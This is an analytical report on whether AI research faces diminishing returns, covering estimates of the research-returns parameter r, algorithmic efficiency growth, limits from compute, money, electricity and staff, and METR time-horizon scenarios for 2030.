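If research triples every year and the flow of new ideas grows by 82 percent a year, then over five years research grows 243-fold and the flow of ideas only 20-fold. Despite these poor returns, the accumulated stock of ideas eventually grows by 82 percent a year too, and continues to do so as long as research keeps tripling. Research productivity, meaning the stock's growth rate divided by the amount of research, then falls by two thirds every year even though the stock's growth doesn't slow.

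(A field that had been improving faster than 82 percent a year would slow to that rate, and one that had been improving more slowly would speed up.)

If the growth of research inputs dropped from 200 to 50 percent a year, the growth of new ideas would eventually drop from 82 to 25 percent. So a low elasticity is not enough to forecast that AI progress will slow. The forecaster also needs a reason to expect inputs to grow more slowly.

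The 82 percent is not a forecast either. In every group of countries that Ulku compared, research spending per person grew by less than 6 percent a year on average. At 6 percent, tripling takes about 19 years, longer than the study period. Nobody knows whether the elasticity would hold if a field tripled its research in one year, because many of the new staff would be inexperienced and many teams might try the same ideas. Any worldwide fall in research productivity that Ulku's year controls hid would also be larger in a field that makes discoveries faster.

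### The age of a research stock

Economists use research stocks, which count past as well as current research, because old research can still be useful. Very little AI research is old, because the field is growing so fast.

Let spending grow at a continuous rate g and let the stock depreciate at a rate d. Spending s years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gs), and a fraction e^(−ds) of it survives. Adding up all past years, the share of the stock that is less than a year old is

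1 − e^(−(g + d))

With 20 percent depreciation and spending that grows by 4 percent a year, the share is 1 − e^(−0.24), or about 21 percent. If spending triples every year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, and the share rises to about 73 percent. The average age of the research falls from about four years to about nine months.

The depreciation rate, which economists have to guess, also matters much less in AI. Raising it from 10 to 40 percent increases the share from 13 to 36 percent in the slow-growing country, but only from 70 to 78 percent in the fast-growing field.

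If AI companies froze their research budgets, forecasts based on the accumulated stock of research would differ greatly from those based on current spending. The stock would double within a year and eventually reach 6.5 times its starting level, because so little had accumulated before. If the slow-growing country froze its spending, its stock would rise by only another 20 percent before levelling off. A forecaster who treated the stock as the input to AI research would therefore expect several more years of rapid growth in inputs, while one who used current spending would expect none.

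Current effort is the better choice in the equation for new ideas, since the knowledge stock A already contains the results of past research.

The lag between research and its results also matters more in AI research. Ulku related patents to the research stock two years earlier. If a country's stock grows by 4 percent a year, the earlier stock is about 8 percent smaller than today's, so a mistake about the lag has little effect. If the stock triples every year, the earlier stock is only a ninth of today's.

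### How r depends on the yardstick

Estimates of r, the returns to research, differ widely between technologies, partly because researchers measure progress in different units. For example, if transistors shrink equally in length and width, the number that fit on a chip rises with the square of the shrinkage. If researchers measured progress by transistor width instead, chips would appear to have improved half as fast with the same research, and their r would fall from about 5 to about 2.5.

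If B is the square of A, B always grows twice as fast as A, so dividing its growth rate by that of research effort gives an r twice as large. The exponent on research effort, λ, stays the same, while 1 − φ halves. The table shows this for the example economy in which λ is 1 and φ is −2.

| | Progress measured by A | Progress measured by A squared |
|---|---|---|
| φ | −2 | −0.5 |
| r | 1/3 | 2/3 |
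| Initial growth | 2% | 4% |
| Years for growth to halve if effort freezes | 17 | 17 |

Squaring A doubles r, but the economy and its future are the same. The halving time, 1 / ((1 − φ) g0), does not change because squaring A halves 1 − φ and doubles g0.

Comparing the r values of 0.5 for patents, 0.3 for national productivity and 5 for transistors therefore cannot show which field has the worst diminishing returns. Comparing them with an estimate for AI algorithms has the same problem. Halving times are safer to compare, as long as each calculation uses the same measure for φ and for the initial growth rate.

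Replacing A with its logarithm can change whether r is constant, as well as its size. If the Epoch Capabilities Index gains the same number of points every year while research effort grows exponentially, its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Using the index itself as A would therefore give returns that fall towards zero. The exponential of the index grows at a constant rate, so using it as A gives a constant r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recommend choosing the version that should eventually grow exponentially when research effort does. This rule is sensible, but it makes the equation fit partly by construction, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the equation is right.

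Test scores with a maximum are an even worse measure of progress, because gains have to shrink as models approach the top. A model that goes from 88 to 92 percent gains only 4 points but eliminates a third of its errors. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) compares research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, which the paper interprets as diminishing returns. Because MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, the drop alone doesn't show that.

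### What a forecaster can keep

The equation for new ideas carries over to AI research, at least as a way to organise the evidence, because its exponents can represent either good or bad returns to research.

AI research also requires tracking inputs, and choosing the right input is harder in a young field. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow measure, such as the number of people working on the best chess programs, can grow much faster than a broad one, such as the number working on all game-playing software, because it starts from a lower base. The narrow measure then gives a lower r for the same progress. Even with a good measure, dividing output growth by input growth gives a reliable r only when both rates have been fairly steady. For the chess program Stockfish, division gives an r of 2.4, while fitting the full equation gives 0.83.

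A forecaster can also keep presuming that φ is below one, so that progress slows if research effort stays fixed. Most of the national estimates and nearly all the studies of single technologies support this. Squaring the measure of progress changes the size of 1 − φ but not its sign, so the conclusion still holds.

The numerical elasticities do not carry over to AI research, and they are uncertain even for the economy they describe. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the American productivity data from 1948 to 2014, they got an r of about 0.25, close to the original estimate. But research and productivity rose so closely together that the 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations for separating λ from φ. They could not rule out that the measured research had no effect on productivity.

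Forecasters often have to borrow estimates for AI from elsewhere. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses an r of 1.25 for AI software, based on fields such as computer vision and chess. Its default value for 1 − φ is 0.32, with about a tenfold range of uncertainty. At that default, and with software efficiency initially growing by 70 percent a year, growth would halve after about 4.5 years if research effort were held constant. A tenfold range centred on the default gives about 1.4 to 14 years, which is too wide to tell whether growth would slow quickly or gradually.

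The long lags in national data should not carry over either. When research effort grows steadily, the gap between current growth and its long-run rate shrinks at roughly λ times the growth rate of effort. If λ is one and effort grows by 6 percent a year, the gap halves in about 12 years. If effort instead triples every year, the gap halves in under eight months. Researchers could therefore see in a few years of good AI data what takes decades to see in national statistics.

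Finally, Jones's link between population and long-run growth depends on researchers being people. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) models research that uses capital as well as labour. In the model, if research capital becomes more productive, ideas accumulate faster, the economy grows faster, and investors can pay for more research capital. Growth is permanently higher, even though research has diminishing returns. How far this result applies to AI depends on which tasks still need people. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, assume that some parts of science will need human judgment for about ten more years. If they are right, the supply of skilled people would still limit research.

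### The economic record as a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. The case for using the economic record as a base rate for AI is that research productivity has fallen in technologies with little in common, from corn to computer chips. People who build a new technology can usually think of reasons why it is exceptional, but most of those reasons would have sounded convincing in earlier cases too. Steady progress in AI is also poor evidence that its research productivity isn't falling, because chips improved steadily while theirs fell.

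In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them Google DeepMind researchers, think it likely that AI research also gets harder as the field matures.

Some evidence comes from AI research itself. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer-science papers and treated each noun that kept appearing in abstracts as an idea. New ideas surged after the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Both times, the surge faded and the number of ideas in use fell from its peak, more steeply after the Transformer. Lu and colleagues consider the data since 2022 too thin for a firm conclusion.

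This is weak support for a low φ, because a method that halves the cost of training may not add any new nouns, and companies keep many of their methods secret. Lu and colleagues also attribute the decline to researchers crowding into the same topics, which universities and funders could change.

Agrawal and colleagues model science in Romer's form, with φ equal to one, so in their model a tool that doubled scientists' productivity would permanently double the growth rate. Yet they would call a rise in economic growth from 2 to 4 percent "transformational", because even small increases in long-term growth have been hard to achieve.

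The best argument against using the base rate to predict an AI slowdown is that the historical record shows falling research productivity much more often than slowing progress. Chips improved and American incomes grew at a steady pace for decades even as research productivity fell. A forecaster relying on this record alone should expect AI research to need more and more inputs, but would have no particular reason to expect progress to slow in the next few years.

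The cases are not a random sample either. Bloom and colleagues looked into many technologies and kept those for which they could match research to results. They left out the falling price of light, for example, because it depended on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not add up all the research behind it. Technologies that advance by drawing on many fields are therefore probably underrepresented, and AI may be one of them. The base rate also depends on which measure of research productivity is used, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five that do not move together.

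A further objection is that no earlier field could copy its researchers. Chip companies took more than four decades to increase their research effort 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues argue that once AI systems can do a researcher's work, a company could increase the number it runs about 20-fold within hours by taking computing power from other uses, or within weeks by installing new chips.

This is a good reason to doubt any forecast that assumes research effort will grow as slowly as it did in the past, but a less convincing reason to expect lasting acceleration. Genewein and colleagues note that their argument covers only the thinking part of research, and artificial researchers would still need to run experiments, possibly on the same chips they run on. A one-time increase in research effort also raises growth only temporarily if φ is below one. If r is one, multiplying total research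 effort by 18 would eventually leave knowledge 18 times as high as it would otherwise have been. If r is one third, knowledge would be only 2.6 times as high.

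## Estimates of the returns to research in AI

Researchers usually estimate r for AI by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have to be continuous rates, so a quantity that triples every year grows at a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1.10 / 1.10, or one.

The ratio is a reliable estimate of r only near steady growth. If companies have just started to hire much faster, their algorithms will not yet reflect all the extra research, and the ratio will be too low. If progress is slowing towards its steady rate, the ratio will be too high.

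The error can be large. For the chess program Stockfish, division gave almost three times the fitted value. Erdil and colleagues estimated λ for Stockfish at about 0.39, and their measure of research effort, the number of tests that developers ran on new versions, grew by 23 percent a year. At those values, the gap between actual growth and its steady rate takes almost eight years to halve, and the data cover only eleven years. In language models, research effort grows so much faster that the gap would halve in under two years, so division is less risky there if research effort has grown steadily for several years.

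### How fast algorithms improve

Many calculations of r start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. The paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by about two thirds a year, which means efficiency roughly tripled each year. A later recalculation with updated data put the 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly efficiency gain at 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

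The study covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies have since put much more work into post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason through a problem before answering. The tripling therefore describes an earlier period, and most newer estimates are higher.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker arrived at about 3.5-fold a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which models how compute and algorithms drive METR's time horizon. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a figure for all training methods. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, classes it as mostly a pretraining figure, because companies publish little about the compute they use after pretraining. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold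 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho based this judgment on earlier estimates and says it might change from one day to the next.

The figures of 3 and 10 differ partly because they cover different things. Post-training can improve performance a lot. On some science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models did as well as conventional models that used about ten times as much pretraining compute.

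Estimates also depend on the method. One approach is to pick a level of capability and measure how fast the minimum compute used to reach it falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, applied this approach to models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the minimum fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Such results can depend on a handful of models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that extrapolating from that pair would give a fivefold improvement every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year.

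The other approach, used in the 2024 study, fits a statistical model to all the data at once. The study assumed that every company had equally good algorithms at any given moment, which is clearly false. Ho reports an argument by Whitfill that this assumption could have led the study to overestimate the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

Many of these estimates also count gains from better data as gains from algorithms. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it learned from, with 3 percent of the training compute, but the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Ho thinks most of the progress may come from data. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

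So efficiency probably grows several-fold a year if better data counts as part of it. The evidence is not good enough to tell 3-fold growth from 10-fold, and using the higher figure instead of the lower is enough to double the estimate of r.

### How fast research effort grows

AI research uses people, compute for experiments and, increasingly, compute to run AI systems that help with tasks such as writing code. To combine these inputs, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth rate of each by its share of spending. This weighting is correct if companies divide their budgets so that the last dollar they spend on staff adds as much research as the last dollar they spend on compute.

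Suppose that staff take up a third of the research budget and grow 2.5-fold a year, while experimental compute takes up the rest and grows 3.3-fold. Research effort then grows at

(1/3) × ln 2.5 + (2/3) × ln 3.3 ≈ 1.10

which is a tripling every year. The growth rates in this example are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold.

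The spending shares are largely unknown. One estimate from 2024 puts researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of training a model, but companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets, and there is no data on what they spend on running AI systems for research. The shares matter less if the inputs grow at similar rates. With the two growth rates in the example, any split gives an r between 0.9 and 1.2 if efficiency triples.

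A bigger problem is that the available figures cover more than research. Staff counts include salespeople and lawyers, and the chip figure includes chips that serve customers. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Because computing power keeps getting cheaper, the amount of compute grows faster than the spending.

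In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this to mean that research effort is growing much faster than before, but their formula does not imply that. Moving a chip from experiments to coding increases one input and reduces another, so research effort rises only if the chip contributes more to research when used for coding. It probably does, or OpenAI would not have moved so many, but nobody outside the company knows how much more it contributes.

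The numerator and denominator also often come from different periods. The tripling of efficiency is an average over 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures begin in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and AI companies have hired rapidly since. If research effort grew more slowly before then, dividing the older figure by the newer one gives an r that is too low.

### Estimates from chess to language models

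Erdil and colleagues had no estimate for language models in 2024, so they turned to other kinds of software. The best data were for Stockfish, a chess engine. They used 255 measurements of its playing strength and converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They estimated an r of 0.83 for Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15.

For four other fields, they had only the average rate of improvement and the number of people who had published papers on the subject. They began with a range of plausible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and used the data to narrow it.

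| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method for problems such as scheduling) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

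Linear programming improved about eight times more slowly than computer vision, yet its r is only slightly lower, because its number of researchers also grew much more slowly. The high estimate for SAT solvers is based on little evidence. Erdil and colleagues got a doubling time of two years by combining Moore's law with a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

In a 2025 study for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave more weight to language models. They started from the 2024 estimate that training efficiency doubles about every 8 months, which they considered too slow because it leaves out post-training. Another analysis had found that the cost of running a model of a given quality halves every 3.6 months, which they considered too fast because it includes cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of about 6 months,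 or fourfold growth a year, and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their range for r as 1 to 4.

Measures of efficiency also leave out new abilities. Eth and Davidson think these have done more to make AI useful than getting old abilities with less compute. Counting new abilities would raise r, but nobody has a common unit for adding them to efficiency gains.

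Estimates of r now exist for language models, so forecasters no longer have to rely on those for chess or computer vision. Tadepalli cites a 2025 estimate by Ho and Whitfill of 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Tadepalli's own estimate, from October 2026, is 1.07. It mainly concerns the efficiency of running models, since that determines how many AI researchers a company could run on its chips. The main source is the falling price of open models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Combined with three estimates of training efficiency, this gives efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at AI companies grow about 2.4-fold. The 95 percent interval for r, from 0.45 to 2.52, includes almost every central estimate in the earlier work.

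### Three values of r

The table gives r for three combinations of growth rates within the range of the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues use the combination in the middle row.

| Yearly growth of efficiency | Yearly growth of research effort | r | Efficiency growth if the growth rate of research effort halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4-fold | ln 3 / ln 4 = 0.8 | 1.7-fold |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | ln 3 / ln 3 = 1 | 1.7-fold |
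| 10-fold | 3-fold | ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 | 3.2-fold |

For the question of a slowdown, the choice between these rows matters surprisingly little. Anyone who calculates r by dividing two growth rates has assumed that efficiency growth is proportional to research growth. If research effort grows half as fast, efficiency eventually grows half as fast too, whatever the value of r. (A 1.7-fold gain is half of a 3-fold gain in continuous terms, because 1.7 × 1.7 is about 3.)

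The same is true if research effort stops growing. The growth rate of efficiency then takes 1 / ((1 − φ) g0) to halve, which on a steady path equals 1 / (λ × the earlier growth rate of research effort). This time does not depend on r, because a higher r makes growth fade more slowly for each gain in efficiency but also means that the gains had been coming faster, and the two effects cancel. If research effort had been tripling every year, growth would halve after 11 months with a λ of one, and after about 2.3 years with the λ from Stockfish. With a λ of one half and an r of one, efficiency would rise 14-fold in the five years after research effort stopped growing, compared with 243-fold if it had kept tripling every year.

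So a freeze would slow algorithmic progress within a few years at most, as long as φ is below one. Dividing growth rates cannot test whether φ is below one, because any positive ratio implies that it is. There is little other evidence about φ in AI. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* found that the number of authors and the length of reference lists in AI papers grew between 1983 and 2023, as one would expect if each new contribution required more knowledge, but changes in academic customs over those forty years may also explain the growth.

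The value of r matters much more if AI systems do the research themselves, because it then helps determine whether progress can speed up without more people or chips.

### Algorithms that depend on scale

All these estimates treat better algorithms as a product of research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured improvement appears only when developers also use far more training compute.

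An earlier analysis had put the total improvement in compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. To find where the gains had come from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Most saved less than half the compute. All the tested innovations together gave a 7.9-fold improvement, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested factors, the total was under 100-fold.

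They then compared designs at several sizes. The Transformer replaced the LSTM, a standard design for language models. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimate that the switch cut the compute needed 352-fold. A better way of dividing compute between larger models and more training data, which also helps most at large scale, cut it another 3.7-fold, and all other changes cut it 2.6-fold. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

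In models that need little compute, the improvement may have been only 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives over ten years.

The LSTMs in the experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute assumed for 2023, so a small error in the measured trend becomes a large one when extrapolated that far. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also considered whether newer methods gain more from scale and found the effect negligible. Ho, who worked on that study, now gives the new results considerable weight, because earlier studies mostly assumed that scale made no difference to the gains or had too little data to detect one. The exact multiples could easily be wrong, but the Transformer's growing advantage is visible in the experiments themselves.

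If compute stopped growing, part of the measured progress in algorithms would stop at once. In the calculations of Gundlach and colleagues, the advantage of a modern Transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year simply because developers use about four times as much compute each year. Anyone measuring progress against the LSTM would count that growth as better algorithms, even if nobody had invented anything. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same series of models shows no growth in efficiency, only a constant twofold advantage.

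Freezing compute would also make new methods harder to find. A method that works well only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers who can't run a large one may discard it.

The usual estimates of r therefore count gains from bigger training runs as gains from research, which biases them upward. If measured efficiency triples in a year but scaling alone would have raised it 1.63-fold, research accounts for a gain of 3 / 1.63, or 1.84-fold. If research effort also triples, r is ln 1.84 / ln 3, or about 0.56 instead of one. Ho points out that many estimates also need an upward correction, because they assume that efficiency only triples each year, and thinks the net effect is unclear.

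Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale, but argue that a halt in compute growth would not necessarily hold algorithms back. Developers knew that their compute would keep growing, so they looked for methods that would work well with more of it and had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, developers would redirect their research towards such methods, which university laboratories with small budgets already study.

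The reply is a good reason not to assume that the past bias towards scale would continue if compute stopped growing. But university researchers have had a strong incentive to improve small training runs for years, and the gains at that scale were still modest. Recent progress from better training data is stronger evidence for the reply. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. This kind of progress could continue for a time if companies ran short of chips, but probably not if they ran short of money, because OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

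## Projections from limits on compute, money and staff

AI companies may run short of chips, money or researchers before AI systems can make up for the shortage. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so that r is one. If research effort then stops growing, the formula for constant research effort implies that the growth rate of efficiency halves after about 0.9 years if 1 − φ is 1, and after about 1.8 years if 1 − φ is 0.5.

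In a milder case, research effort keeps growing at half its earlier rate, or 1.7-fold a year. Efficiency growth then falls towards the same rate over several years. The table shows efficiency growth at three dates, as a yearly multiple, and the total gain over five years.

| Research effort | 1 − φ | Pace after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Total gain in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
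| Keeps tripling | 0.5 or 1 | 3-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold | 243-fold |
| Grows half as fast | 0.5 | 2.4-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.9-fold | 48-fold |
| Grows half as fast | 1 | 2.2-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.8-fold | 30-fold |
| Stops growing | 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold | 14-fold |
| Stops growing | 1 | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold | 6.5-fold |

A chip shortage would slow AI progress more than the table suggests, because companies also need chips to train the models. Training compute for the leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, according to *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). Forecasters often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold.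 If training compute and research effort both stopped growing, growth in effective compute would immediately fall to threefold a year, which is a drop of more than half when measured as a continuous growth rate. Algorithmic progress would begin to slow only after that.

### From compute to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* converts slower compute growth into later dates for METR's time horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that the horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve according to the equation for new ideas, with experimental compute as the only research input. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

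growth of the time horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of the horizon to training compute. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and r is the indirect effect through better algorithms.

OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. From this, Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

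They checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a fairly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. The elasticity was about 0.45, so a model with twice the training compute could handle tasks about 37 percent longer. However, the line flattens a little for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

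Leaving out human researchers makes little difference to the result. When Whitfill and colleagues added them, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Leaving out AI researchers matters much more, because it assumes that AI labour cannot make up for missing chips. The forecast is explicitly conditional on this assumption.

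The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as the press reported them in 2025, and assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at the past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. As a result, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

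Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If growth falls to a third of its earlier rate, a milestone that was one year away is delayed by two years, and one that was three years away by six. Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the diminishing returns in their data, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability grew from two years to seven.

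So far, time horizons have grown faster than even the trend without a slowdown, in which they doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year, and that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. This doesn't test the predicted delays, because compute growth was not expected to slow until about 2028. But it casts doubt on the claim that horizons grow in proportion to compute, because the growth rate of compute would also have had to almost double.

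METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was sure that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that share very uncertain. The finding covers only one company and is based on an index of benchmark scores instead of time horizons. Still, Whitfill and colleagues had excluded this kind of acceleration by assumption.

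*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicted that limits on compute would somewhat slow the growth of time horizons, but that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

A less dramatic explanation for the faster growth is that reinforcement learning used to take up a small part of training compute, so companies could expand it much faster than their total compute. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this gives a one-time boost that ends when reinforcement learning catches up with pretraining, and that it moves the long-term trend forward by less than a year. Another post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted in early 2026 that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Growth had not slowed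 by November 2026. The prediction covers another year, but the explanation is weaker than it was in January because the boost should have been fading by now.

### How soon each limit could bind

Hobbs and colleagues expect electricity to be the first limit, in about 2030. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year until then, the largest training run will use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 did and draw about 6 gigawatts. The largest sites for a single AI company due for completion in 2026 draw about 1 gigawatt each. Six gigawatts is little more than 1 percent of average American electricity use, but almost a third of what all the country's data centres were using in 2024, when researchers made the estimate. The country could generate that much, but getting it to a few sites in time is harder. Companies can ease this problem by spreading a training run over several data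 centres, as Google did for Gemini Ultra.

Residents can object to a site even where there is enough power. Hobbs and colleagues report that Google stopped work on a data centre in Chile after concerns about water and restarted the process. In Iowa, a cluster of data centres reportedly used 6 percent of the district's water in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4. Newer designs recirculate their cooling water, and Microsoft expects its first such sites in late 2027, so water may matter less over time. Local opposition usually delays or moves a project. It would reduce total computing capacity only if so many places refused at once that companies ran out of good alternatives.

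Chips had not become a tight limit by the end of 2025. Korinek and McKelvey estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that raw AI computing capacity in the United States more than tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Hobbs and colleagues expect chip production to start limiting training runs at about the same time as electricity does, or slightly later.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that delivery times could slow growth in compute before any outright shortage does. A company can rent a modest amount of compute at short notice, but buying tens of thousands of chips takes roughly half a year. Larger expansions can also need new buildings and power connections. The company then has to commit the money well before it knows whether its previous expansion paid off, and each tenfold increase takes longer than the last.

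Simple arithmetic is most informative about the limit on money. American spending on AI compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI. Spending therefore grew about 2.4-fold a year. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so spending on AI compute equaled about 0.7 percent of output in 2025. If spending kept growing at that rate and the economy stayed about the same size, the share would be about 10 percent in 2028 and over 100 percent in 2031.

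Spending therefore has to slow within about five years unless AI makes the economy grow enormously. It could slow much sooner if investors lose patience. Compute would still grow, because chips deliver about 30 percent more performance per dollar each year. But if spending only kept pace with a slow-growing economy, compute would grow about 1.3-fold a year instead of threefold, which is about a quarter of the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. If horizons grow in proportion to compute, their doubling time would lengthen from seven months to more than two years.

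Better algorithms could raise or lower spending on AI compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* explains that as AI gets cheaper, companies will spend a larger share of the economy's output on AI compute if AI mainly replaces other goods and services, and a smaller share if it mainly complements them. Epoch AI thinks replacement is more likely, in which case spending would reach the limits described in the previous paragraphs sooner.

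Limits on data are harder to assess. The amount used to train leading models has grown 2.6-fold a year since 2010, faster than people add text to the web. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless expect datasets to keep growing until 2030, because developers can also use video and audio and can have models generate practice problems with answers that a program can check. Such problems are plentiful in mathematics and coding but scarce in work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. A shortage of data might therefore slow progress in only some abilities.

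Staff numbers can't grow at recent rates for long either. A company with 5,000 employees that grew 2.5-fold a year would have almost 500,000 after five years. At OpenAI's growth rate of 1.6-fold a year, it would have about 52,000. That is possible, but most of those employees would have to come from other fields.

None of these limits seems likely to slow AI progress much in the next year. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that algorithms, compute or data would cause a major slowdown over the coming 12 months. However, METR had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the review and said it was not confident in this conclusion. Outsiders cannot check it because, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

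The timing of such limits is also easy to get wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, once judged it almost certain that computing for AI could not keep growing at the previous decade's rate, and expected researchers to turn to more specialised methods. Spending cannot grow exponentially forever, so such a forecast will eventually come true, but forecasters need to know the year. The turn away from ever-larger computing budgets that CSET expected has not happened yet.

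### Scenarios for 2030

Hobbs and colleagues combined these uncertainties into four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed the research, interviewed experts and extrapolated trends, using evidence up to October 2025. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. The experts mostly expected something like the slowing or continuing scenario, but none would rule out a wide range of other outcomes.

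Each scenario has markers for mid-2030, including the length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The starting point is 137 minutes, the length for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025.

| Scenario | Assumption | Software tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | The horizon doubles once more and stops | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
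| Continues | The horizon doubles every 7 months | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

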